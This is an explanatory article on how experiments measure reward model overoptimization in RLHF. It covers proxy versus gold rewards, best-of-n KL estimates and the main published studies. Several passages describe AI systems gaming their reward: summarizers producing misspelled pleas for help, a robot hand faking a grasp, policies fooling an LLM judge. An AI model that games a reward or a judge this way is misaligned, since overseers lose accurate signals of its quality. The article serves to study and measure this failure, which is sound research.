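# Measuring reward model overoptimization: how the experiments are designed and what they have found

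## What an overoptimization experiment has to show

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second neural network that rates the quality of answers. Developers fit the reward model to people's judgements about which of two answers is better, but it captures those judgements imperfectly. Training the language model to raise its score improves its answers at first, but after some point the answers get worse while the score keeps rising.

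Overoptimization is a problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the standard procedures for turning a text predictor into an assistant. Measuring it takes some care because the reward model's score can rise whether or not the answers are improving, and milder problems can also make the score diverge from the quality it stands for.

### The training pipeline

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two answers to a prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model. The language model being optimized is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses actions. The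 reference policy is the model as it was before this optimization.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which gives every answer a hidden strength and treats people's choices as noisy evidence about it. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

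Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. To fit the reward model, developers minimize the average of this loss over all the comparisons they collected:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores it two points below. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss. A reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, which matters when comparing two reward models.

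There are two common ways to optimize against the finished reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In best-of-n, the parameters stay fixed. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods change the distribution of answers that reach the user.

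The usual measure of how different is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. With π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀ for the reference policy, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

averaged over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and it grows large when the new policy puts a lot of probability on answers that the old one rarely gave. A policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gave one time in fifty has moved log 50, or about 3.9 nats. Nobody can sum over every possible answer a language model might write, so in practice researchers sample answers from the policy and average log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the sample. Many developers also subtract a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The policy then maximizes its mean reward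 minus β times the KL divergence, where a larger β keeps it closer to where it started.

Goodhart's law is the reason to expect trouble from optimizing against a reward model. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The best-known version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an illustration. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons a reward model learns from, the model will learn to reward length in general, and a policy under enough pressure will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

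### Proxy reward and gold reward

An overoptimization experiment needs two scores. The proxy reward is the score the policy optimizes. The gold reward is the score the experimenter treats as the truth and never optimizes directly. It might come from human raters, an answer key, or, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model that stands in for the human raters. If the proxy reward has risen a great deal during training, the experimenter might draw any of three discouraging conclusions about the gold reward, which require very different amounts of evidence.

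The weakest is that the proxy overstates the gain. Gold reward has risen too, only by less than the proxy suggests. Plain noise is enough to bring this about. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent noise. Choosing answers with a high proxy score then means choosing partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed,

expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

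With equal variances, each point of proxy reward adds half a point of gold reward. The gap between the two widens as optimization continues, but the gold reward never falls. Because the gold reward did fall in their experiments, they conclude that this simple kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation.

To show that a proxy overstates the gain, an experimenter needs proxy and gold scores from before and after optimization, on a common scale. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy equal to the gold reward plus a constant differs from it everywhere but does no harm, since it ranks every answer correctly. Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap between the two has grown since the reference policy. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, Gao and colleagues shift each model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero.

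A stronger claim is that gold reward has stopped rising while proxy reward keeps rising. Wahi describes a production system in which an edit to a prompt raised the pass rate on one check by an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit had adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change. To show such a plateau during a training run, an experimenter needs to measure gold reward at several levels of optimization pressure, each time precisely enough to tell a flat line from a slow climb. Even then, the plateau may not be a sign of overoptimization, because gold reward also stops rising when a policy already gives the best answers it can.

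The strongest claim is that gold reward falls while proxy reward rises. To support it, the experimenter has to find two points in the run where the later one has higher proxy reward and lower gold reward, with a difference in gold reward larger than measurement error. The highest of a dozen noisy gold reward readings will usually have lower readings after it, even if the true curve is flat. To avoid mistaking this noise for a real drop, the experimenter can locate the peak on one set of prompts and measure the drop on another.

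From here on, overoptimization means only this last case. Other writers use the word more loosely. Gao and colleagues themselves sometimes measure overoptimization by the proxy-gold gap, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the term as a near-synonym of reward hacking. Reward hacking is broader, because a policy can exploit a flaw in the proxy from the start, or without any loss of quality. Overfitting is also different. Lambert explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy improves at earning the proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy is the wrong objective.

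The true reward need not fall as optimization pressure increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses for it: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. Recent experiments with best-of-n show at least some of this variety. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports results separately for datasets on which reward hacking occurs and datasets on which it does not. Each experiment therefore has to demonstrate a decline, because an imperfect proxy does not guarantee one.

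### A worked example with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The reference policy can give three answers to a single prompt: a good one and a mediocre one, each with probability 0.49, and a bad one with probability 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true quality with a spurious feature that is strong in the bad answer. The resulting proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad answer ranks slightly above the good one.

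This proxy would look respectable in testing. Its correlation with true quality is about 0.88 over the reference policy's answers, and it correctly orders about 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different answers. It misorders only pairs that include the bad answer, which turns up once in fifty draws.

Optimization multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(λ × proxy score) and rescales so that the three probabilities sum to one. The result is the policy that maximizes mean proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, with λ = 1/β. (Gans uses λ for the penalty coefficient, so his λ is the reciprocal of the one here.) At λ = 0 the probabilities are unchanged. At λ = 20 the good answer's probability relative to the mediocre one rises by a factor of exp(20 × 0.14), or about 16, while the bad answer's probability relative to the good one rises by a factor of only exp(20 × 0.02), or about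 1.5. Gans calculates the mean true quality at the start and in the limit. The remaining figures here follow by arithmetic from his numbers.

| λ | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.892 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
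| limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

At first, most of the gain in proxy reward comes from moving probability off the mediocre answer, mainly to the good one, so true quality rises. Once the mediocre answer is nearly gone, the only way left to increase proxy reward is to move probability from the good answer to the bad one, which scores 0.02 higher on proxy reward but 0.5 lower on true quality. Mean true quality peaks at about 0.862, near λ = 29, and drops below its starting value near λ = 121, while mean proxy reward rises throughout.

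Best-of-n follows the same pattern. Mean true quality peaks at about 0.844 with four samples per prompt. With a hundred samples, the pool very likely contains the bad answer, which the proxy ranks first whenever it appears, and mean quality falls to about 0.466.

The choice of measuring points can change the conclusion. An experimenter who stopped at λ = 20 would report that the reward model works. One who compared only the start with λ = 100 would see quality rise from 0.743 to about 0.784 and report the same, missing that quality had peaked earlier.

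The example also shows that a claim about the proxy-gold gap is more fragile than a claim about a fall, because the gap depends on the units. Between λ = 0 and λ = 20, the proxy reward rises by 0.062 and true quality by 0.114, so in raw units the proxy seems to understate the gain. Dividing each rise by the standard deviation of that score among the reference policy's answers gives 0.88 for the proxy and 0.73 for quality, so the proxy now overstates the gain. The fall between λ = 20 and λ = 200 remains a fall under any such rescaling, because shifting a score or multiplying it by a positive number cannot turn a decrease into an increase.

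What makes the example easy is that somebody wrote down the true qualities in advance. With a real language model the gold reward is itself only a measurement, and Wahi asks that a study state what its independent evaluation actually measures instead of treating it as an oracle. An experimenter working with a real model has to decide, in roughly this order:

1. what will stand in for the truth, and how to train a proxy on it;
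2. whether to apply pressure by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and in what units to record it;
3. where along the run to measure gold reward, and what curve to fit through the readings;
4. whether to use a KL penalty, and at which strengths;
5. how large to make the reward model, and how many comparisons to give it;
6. which tests to run on the reward model beforehand, so that their predictions can face the outcome;
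7. which independent judges will check the result;
8. which other explanations for a fall in gold reward need ruling out, and by what controls;
9. if there is a remedy to test, what to compare it with, and at what matched level of pressure.

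## Choosing the ground truth and training the proxy

To measure overoptimization, an experimenter must first choose a source of gold reward. Published experiments have used human readers, a large model that stands in for them, or an automatic check against a known correct answer.

| Source of gold reward | Cost of a reading | Noise | What a fall in gold reward means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | High, since someone must read every answer | Considerable, since raters often disagree | People like the answers less |
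| Gold model | Low, since a network does the scoring | Little or none on repeat scoring, but the model has errors of its own | The proxy no longer tracks the model that labelled its training data |
| Exact checker | Very low | Almost none, apart from misread answers | The answers are correct less often |

The source of the ground-truth scores should also supply the proxy's training labels. Suppose a proxy learns helpfulness from human comparisons and the experimenter then measures coding accuracy. If accuracy falls, the proxy may still predict the raters' choices well, and the raters may have cared about something other than code.

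### Human raters

The early evidence came from human judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Paid labelers compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the team fitted a reward model to their choices with the Bradley-Terry loss.

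To find out how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model, the team took an earlier version of theirs, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about three quarters of the eventual training data. They used reinforcement learning to optimize a range of policies against it, each with a different KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the people who wrote the posts. A policy's gold reward was the share of these comparisons in which labelers preferred its summary.

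The Bradley-Terry formula converts proxy reward into a predicted win rate, based on how much higher a summary scores than the author's. The experimenter can then plot predicted and actual win rates on the same axes.

Under light optimization, the labelers liked the summaries better. As optimization continued, the actual win rate fell below the predicted one and the summaries got worse. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

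The team published samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 nats, compared with only 14 and 18 nats for its two final policies. The overoptimized summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended by begging for help. The summaries of other posts follow almost the same template, including the misspellings, though the team notes that they still convey the rough gist.

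A separate test used posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. About 66% of the time, the team's 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the poster's own summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end. More than half of the training posts came from a relationships forum, where that question is a natural way to end. The reward model had probably learned to reward pleas for help in general, which may explain the begging, although nobody tested this directly.

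Stiennon and colleagues also used human raters to compare very different kinds of proxy. They ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post, choosing the best with either a reward model or ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Human preference peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE.

Human labels are noisy. When two labelers judged the same pair in the training data, they agreed 72% of the time. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually bought one label per pair so they could afford to label more pairs.

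Agreement between labelers also depends on which policy wrote the answers. Two labelers agreed about 70% of the time on pairs written by a supervised model, but only about 60% of the time (±6 points) on pairs written by the larger of the final policies. So people may be least consistent on answers from a well-trained policy, which is where an experimenter will look for the peak in the ground-truth score.

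Random disagreement shrinks an effect without reversing it. If each judgment had a 77% chance of being right, regardless of the pair, a true win rate of p would show up as 0.23 + 0.54p, and a real fall of ten points would look like a fall of 5.4. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. For a measured fall from 60% to 57% to be two standard errors from zero, the experimenter needs about 2,150 comparisons at each of the two points. A curve with a dozen points at that precision would take some 26,000 comparisons, or 40% of the total that Stiennon and colleagues collected in their whole project, which took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Larger effects need far fewer comparisons, only about 200 per point for a measured fall from 60% to 50%.

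Systematic error is more dangerous, because collecting more labels does not remove it. For instance, labelers' standards might drift over the months of a project and make later policies look worse than earlier ones. To check for this, the team repeated one comparison in most batches, between the supervised model's summaries and the authors' own, and the result stayed roughly constant. The same check would be useful in any study that spreads human ratings over several weeks.

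The experiment is now six years old. It covered a single task with models that are small by current standards, and its overoptimization curve came from one reward model. It showed that people can see the decline. Measuring how the decline depends on the reward model's size or training data required many more curves, which would have been too expensive to produce with human labelers.

### A gold model in place of the raters

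Gao and colleagues say they replaced people with a model to avoid the expense of human judgments. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to follow instructions. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons, but the new experiment treats its scores as the truth by definition. The model gives the same answer the same score every time, and the experimenters can use it as often as their computing budget allows.

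To produce the proxy's training data, the policy writes two answers to the same prompt, the gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring answer is labeled as preferred. Using the policy's own answers is sensible because developers in ordinary RLHF often collect comparisons on the model they are about to optimize. It also means that as the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy grows, its answers move further from those the proxy trained on.

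Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons in this way and held out 10% of them. The loss on the held-out comparisons measures how well each proxy has learned the gold model's ordering before optimization begins. The team excluded two very small proxies that did barely better than chance. The rest had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold model. Every proxy was smaller than the gold model to make a perfect copy unlikely, since a real reward model cannot reproduce everything in people's judgement either.

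Policies were then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and the gold model scored the resulting answers. Synthetic labels thus replaced human ones in both the proxy's training and the final evaluation.

### Hard labels and recalibration

In this setup, the answer with the higher gold score is always labeled as the preferred one, however small the difference. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier. Their fixed labels, often called hard labels, do have a side effect on the proxy's scores.

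Take two answers whose gold scores differ by 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model the better one should win 62% of the time. Now imagine a proxy that has learned the gold scores perfectly except for a scale factor c, so that it puts the two answers 0.5c apart. With a hard label its loss on this pair is

−log σ(0.5c),

which keeps shrinking as c grows. With a label drawn at random according to the Bradley-Terry probability, the expected loss is

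−0.62 · log σ(0.5c) − 0.38 · log σ(−0.5c),

which is lowest at c = 1.

| Scale factor c | Win probability implied by the proxy | Loss with a hard label | Expected loss with a random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.89 |

Hard labels therefore push the proxy towards near-certain preferences between answers that the gold model scores almost equally. In practice the scale of the proxy's scores does not grow forever, because the proxy misorders some pairs and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. But the scale then depends on how often the proxy is wrong. A large, accurate proxy will tend to have more widely spread scores than a small, inaccurate one, so a one-point gain does not mean the same thing on both.

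Gao and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each proxy's scores by the factor that best fits a validation set of soft labels, which record the gold model's probability (62% in the example) instead of only the winner. They also divide the gold scores by their standard deviation. Together with the shift to a common zero point, these steps make proxies of different sizes comparable. Without the recalibration, part of any gap between proxy and gold scores could come from hard labels stretching the proxy's scores.

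They make all these adjustments after the experiments. The timing makes no difference for best-of-n, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which answer scores highest. They expect little or no effect on reinforcement learning, because their training algorithm's steps don't depend on the overall scale of the loss. That reasoning applies to their main runs, which had no KL penalty. With a penalty, tripling the reward has the same effect as dividing β by three, so an experimenter who wants to compare penalties across proxies should recalibrate before training.

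### The same design with larger models

Two studies recreate the setup with much larger gold models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as an LLM judge.

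| | Gao and colleagues | Aouad and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 6B reward model | 70B reward model built on Llama 3.3 | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
| Proxies | 3M to 3B, same architecture as the gold model | Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | Qwen3, 1.7B to 14B |
| Answers in the training data | The policy's own | The reference policy's own | Written by a pool of other models |
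| Labels | Higher gold score wins | Higher gold score wins, or random draw | Score from 0 to 9 for each answer |
| Training data for the proxy | 90,000 comparisons | 600 to 300,000 comparisons | About 164,000 examples |
| Optimization | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning | Best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers | Reinforcement learning |

Aouad and colleagues build their largest dataset from only 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of answers to each, and evaluate on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. Using separate prompts for evaluation matters more in their design than in most, because a proxy trained on 300 pairs per prompt could learn what makes a good answer to those particular prompts, and testing it on them would then overstate how well it works on new ones.

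They also label the same 300,000 pairs twice, once with hard labels and once by drawing each winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The two sets of labels differ on 33.6% of pairs. So in a typical pair, the answer that the gold model scores higher has only about a two-in-three chance of winning a random draw, while a hard label always marks it as the winner. It follows that two independent random draws on the same pair would agree between 55% and 66% of the time. This is close to the 60% agreement between Reddit labelers on pairs from the trained policy, which makes random labels a reasonable imitation of human noise.

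An experimenter can run both versions. Hard labels are less noisy than human labels, so a proxy trained on them is probably better than a reward model trained on the same number of human comparisons. Random labels make the experiment more realistic, but they also make the results more scattered.

The judge used by Liu and colleagues avoids the calibration problem. It gives each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9, and the proxy learns to predict that score, so both are on the same scale from the start. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the proxy's expected score, which is the average of the scores from 0 to 9 weighted by the probability the proxy assigns to each. The expected score distinguishes answers that would otherwise tie at, say, 7.

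Because Liu and colleagues trained the proxy on answers written by other models, KL divergence from the reference policy no longer measures how far the policy has moved from the proxy's training data. The policy's answers could already be unlike that data before optimization starts. But the proxy sees a wider range of writing, and Liu and colleagues give generalization as their reason for the choice.

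They decided against using a Qwen3 model as the gold judge because all their proxies are Qwen3 models and the judge might have been biased. They also added a rule and some formatting safeguards to the judge's instructions after policies in preliminary runs produced text designed to get high scores. When the proxies were trained to output a score directly, proxy reward kept rising while gold reward began to fall, as in the earlier work. Other proxies learned to reason before scoring by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. Policies trained on those proxies scored very well with the gold judge, though partly by fooling it.

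### Exact checkers

For some tasks, a program can replace the human or model judge. It can compare the last number in an answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. The GSM8K experiment in *From Curiosity to Caution* used this kind of gold reward, so a gold model's biases cannot explain the fall in accuracy there.

The experimenter can use the checker that supplies the gold reward to create the proxy's training data too, pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one and marking the correct one as preferred. This gives the proxy and the gold reward the same target. A general reward model trained on human preferences could also serve as the proxy, but a loss of accuracy might then reflect a preference it learned for, say, friendlier explanations.

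Checking answers with a program has its own problems. If optimization changes how a policy formats its answers, the program may stop finding the final number, and accuracy will appear to drop even though only the layout has changed. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong at each level of optimization pressure will catch this. A policy can also reach the right number by bad reasoning, which a final-answer check counts as a success. The method also covers only tasks with checkable answers, which limits its relevance because RLHF is largely meant for tasks without them.

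Developers make the same division when they train real systems. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general helpfulness and safety. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and the team used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that longer training on them may lead to reward hacking.

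Their published benchmarks include both exact checks and judged ones. Over that last stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge picks the better answer, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Its score on MATH-500, where answers are either right or wrong, rose from 95.4 to 97.3, and its score on the LiveCodeBench coding tests rose from 64.6 to 65.9. A few other scores fell, most of all on C-SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese, which dropped from 66.9 to 63.7. These results don't demonstrate overoptimization, because the scores come only from the start and end of the stage, and the preference-based rewards were used for less than a quarter of it. The rule-based rewards also supported mathematics and code throughout.

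### What a synthetic gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to the synthetic setup, which is that it can't detect errors in the labels. In real RLHF, the reward model may fail to match the labels, and the labels may fail to match what people want. When a gold model's score counts as the truth, the labels are right by definition and only the reward model can be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. If a synthetic gold model made the same mistake as those human raters, the experiment would count this behavior as a success.

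"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. In its experiments, the proxy and the gold model share an architecture and both descend from OpenAI's language models, so an answer that exploits a flaw in the proxy may exploit the same flaw in the gold model.

One of their examples shows how this could happen. The prompt is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With ten samples, the proxy picks "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 samples, it picks an answer that describes potholes as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in, which has a gold score of 0.55. The policy has improved by the experiment's definition of truth, but anyone who asked the riddle would prefer the sponge. A single prompt is little evidence about averages, but if the same thing happened across many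 prompts, gold reward would fall later than human approval, or not fall at all.

The bias can also run the other way. A gold model is also a trained network, and heavily optimized answers can be as unlike its training data as they are unlike the proxy's, so it might give a low score to an unusual answer that people would have liked. A synthetic curve therefore may not peak where a human one would, and there is no simple correction. Taking the gold model and the proxies from different families, as both 2026 studies do, should reduce the overlap in their errors but will not remove it, because different developers train on much of the same public text.

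The Reddit experiment at least shows that the decline is not an artefact of using one model to grade another, since people judged those summaries and people do not share the quirks of a pretrained network. This rules out the most sceptical reading of the synthetic results, that gold reward falls only because gold models score unusual text oddly.

The experiment by Stiennon and colleagues is much weaker evidence about labels that fail to match intent. Labelers supplied both the proxy's training data and the gold reward, so any mistaken preference they held would have affected both and gone unnoticed. The team had good reason to worry about this, because labelers in an earlier project using the same method had favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the researchers thought the results fairly poor. This time the team trained its labelers closely and checked their judgements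 against its own, finding 77% agreement. This safeguard still relies on people noticing what is wrong with a summary. Raters could easily reject one containing "pls halp", but they would find it far harder to catch a policy that had learned to be wrong in fluent, confident prose.

The human evidence also doesn't show whether synthetic curves peak in the right place. Testing that would require scoring the same optimized policies with both a gold model and human raters. Stiennon and colleagues had no gold model, Gao and colleagues report no human ratings of their optimized policies, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. If a synthetic curve declines steeply, a partial check would need only 200 human comparisons for each of four policies spread along it. That would be enough to see whether the win rate as judged by people also drops by ten points. Locating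 the human peak to within a few points of win rate would take thousands of comparisons.

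## Applying optimization pressure and measuring how much was applied

In published experiments, researchers raise the trained proxy's score by controlled amounts using best-of-n, reweighting of a fixed pool of answers, or reinforcement learning. Best-of-n and reweighting take little compute because they need no further training of the language model. Reinforcement learning takes far more compute but can optimize the proxy's score much further.

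### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

Best-of-n is the least compute-intensive experiment to start with, because only the proxy needs training. The experimenter samples answers from the reference policy once and scores them with the proxy and the gold model. Other proxies can then score the same answers, so testing ten proxies takes little more compute than testing one.

Best-of-n is also a competitive way to improve a model's answers. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, reports that the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, beat the version trained by reinforcement learning. This may be partly because WebGPT visits many more websites in 64 attempts than in one.

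To put best-of-n on the same axis as other methods, the experimenter has to convert n into a KL divergence. Take all the answers the reference policy could give to a prompt, rank them by proxy score, and let u be the share of probability that lies below a given answer. For one random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's position has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor among the winners:

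KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n among winners.

A policy that gave only answers from the top 1/n of the ranking would have a KL divergence of exactly log n. Best-of-n has a KL divergence up to one nat lower, because the best of n draws sometimes falls outside the top 1/n.

The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Matching that with best-of-n takes about 60,000 samples per prompt. The Reddit summarizer whose summaries begged for help had moved 250 nats, which would take roughly 10¹⁰⁹ samples. Researchers can therefore use best-of-n to find where the decline begins, but not to see what a badly overoptimized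 policy looks like.

### When the formula overstates the divergence

Researchers treated this expression as exact for years, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which has the higher reward. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

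The derivation above treats u as continuous, which is reasonable only if each answer is rare. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above about five in a billion. Answers of a few hundred words easily meet this condition, but short factual answers don't. With Gemma 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already noticeably too high at around n = 20.

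For such prompts they propose an estimate based on ε, the reference policy's probability of the answer that best-of-n selected:

estimate = q · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/ε], where q = (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Here q is the chance that none of the n samples is that answer. If the answer is very rare, q is close to 1 and the estimate reduces to the usual formula. If the answer is common, q is close to 0 and the estimate becomes log(1/ε), the divergence of a policy that always gives that answer. The experimenter averages the estimate over many selected answers.

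In the worked example with three answers, the true KL divergence at n = 100 is 3.10 nats. The usual formula gives 3.62, while the new estimate averages 3.12. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average never falls below the true value. They have not proved it, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

Tied scores cause the same problem even when every answer is rare. Suppose the proxy is an LLM judge that gives whole-number scores, and a tenth of the reference policy's answers get the top score. If ties are broken at random, best-of-n cannot push the KL divergence above log 10, or about 2.3 nats, because it cannot favor one top-scoring answer over another.

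These errors all overstate the KL divergence, so a best-of-n curve that relies on the formula may place its peak at too high a KL divergence and make the method look less efficient than it is. The errors don't change the height of the curve.

The proxy's win rate is a poor substitute for KL as evidence of progress. Among n + 1 random answers, each is equally likely to score highest on the proxy, so the best of n beats one further answer with probability n/(n + 1) if there are no ties. This probability is 80% at n = 4 and 98.5% at n = 64. A proxy that assigned scores at random would have the same win rates, so only the gold win rate provides information about quality.

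### Getting every n from one pool

The obvious way to measure gold reward at n = 1,000 is to draw 1,000 answers, record the gold reward of the one with the highest proxy reward, and repeat. This is very wasteful, because each set of 1,000 answers gives only one measurement, which can't be reused for other values of n. An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, describes a more efficient method that both Gao's and Aouad's teams later adopted.

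The experimenter draws one pool of N answers per prompt and sorts them from lowest to highest proxy reward. In principle, one could then take every possible subset of n answers, find its winner and average the winners' gold rewards. The answer at rank i wins exactly when the other n − 1 members of the subset come from the i − 1 answers below it. Counting those subsets gives the average directly:

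expected gold reward at n = Σᵢ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] · gold(i),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and i runs from n to N.

Suppose a pool has four answers with gold rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, listed from lowest to highest proxy reward. The middle columns show the weight on each answer.

| n | Gold 0.1 | Gold 0.4 | Gold 0.9 | Gold 0.2 | Expected gold reward |
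|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |

Gold reward rises and then falls, because the proxy's favourite answer is a poor one. A real experiment averages such curves over many prompts.

The estimator is unbiased at every n, but it is much less precise when n is large. With 8,192 answers per prompt, as in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, the top 35 answers carry about 99% of the weight at n = 1,000. At n = 8,192 only the top answer counts, so the estimate for their 128 evaluation prompts uses just 128 gold scores from more than a million answers. Any decline in the gold score would appear at large n, so it is safer to keep n well below the number of answers per prompt, or to use more prompts with fewer answers to each.

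A smooth curve can still be imprecise. Measurements at neighbouring values of n share most of their answers, so their errors are correlated, and the curve can bend smoothly downwards by chance. Error bars should come from resampling whole prompts.

When people supply the gold reward, rating the entire pool is impractical, so the experimenter can draw answers in proportion to the weights and send only those to raters. *WebGPT* instead averaged the scores of a second reward model, trained on a separate split of the data. This average predicted human preference well for n up to 64. *WebGPT* warns that it would probably be too optimistic at large enough n, because the second model would eventually be overoptimized too.

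### Reweighting the same pool

A pool of scored answers also allows a rough simulation of reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues give each of the S answers to a prompt a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy reward r:

wᵢ = exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ).

The gold reward at pressure λ is the weighted average of the answers' gold rewards, and the KL divergence on the pool is Σᵢ wᵢ log(S·wᵢ). The three-answer example used the same rule with known probabilities. On a sampled pool, these values approximate what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach if training worked perfectly.

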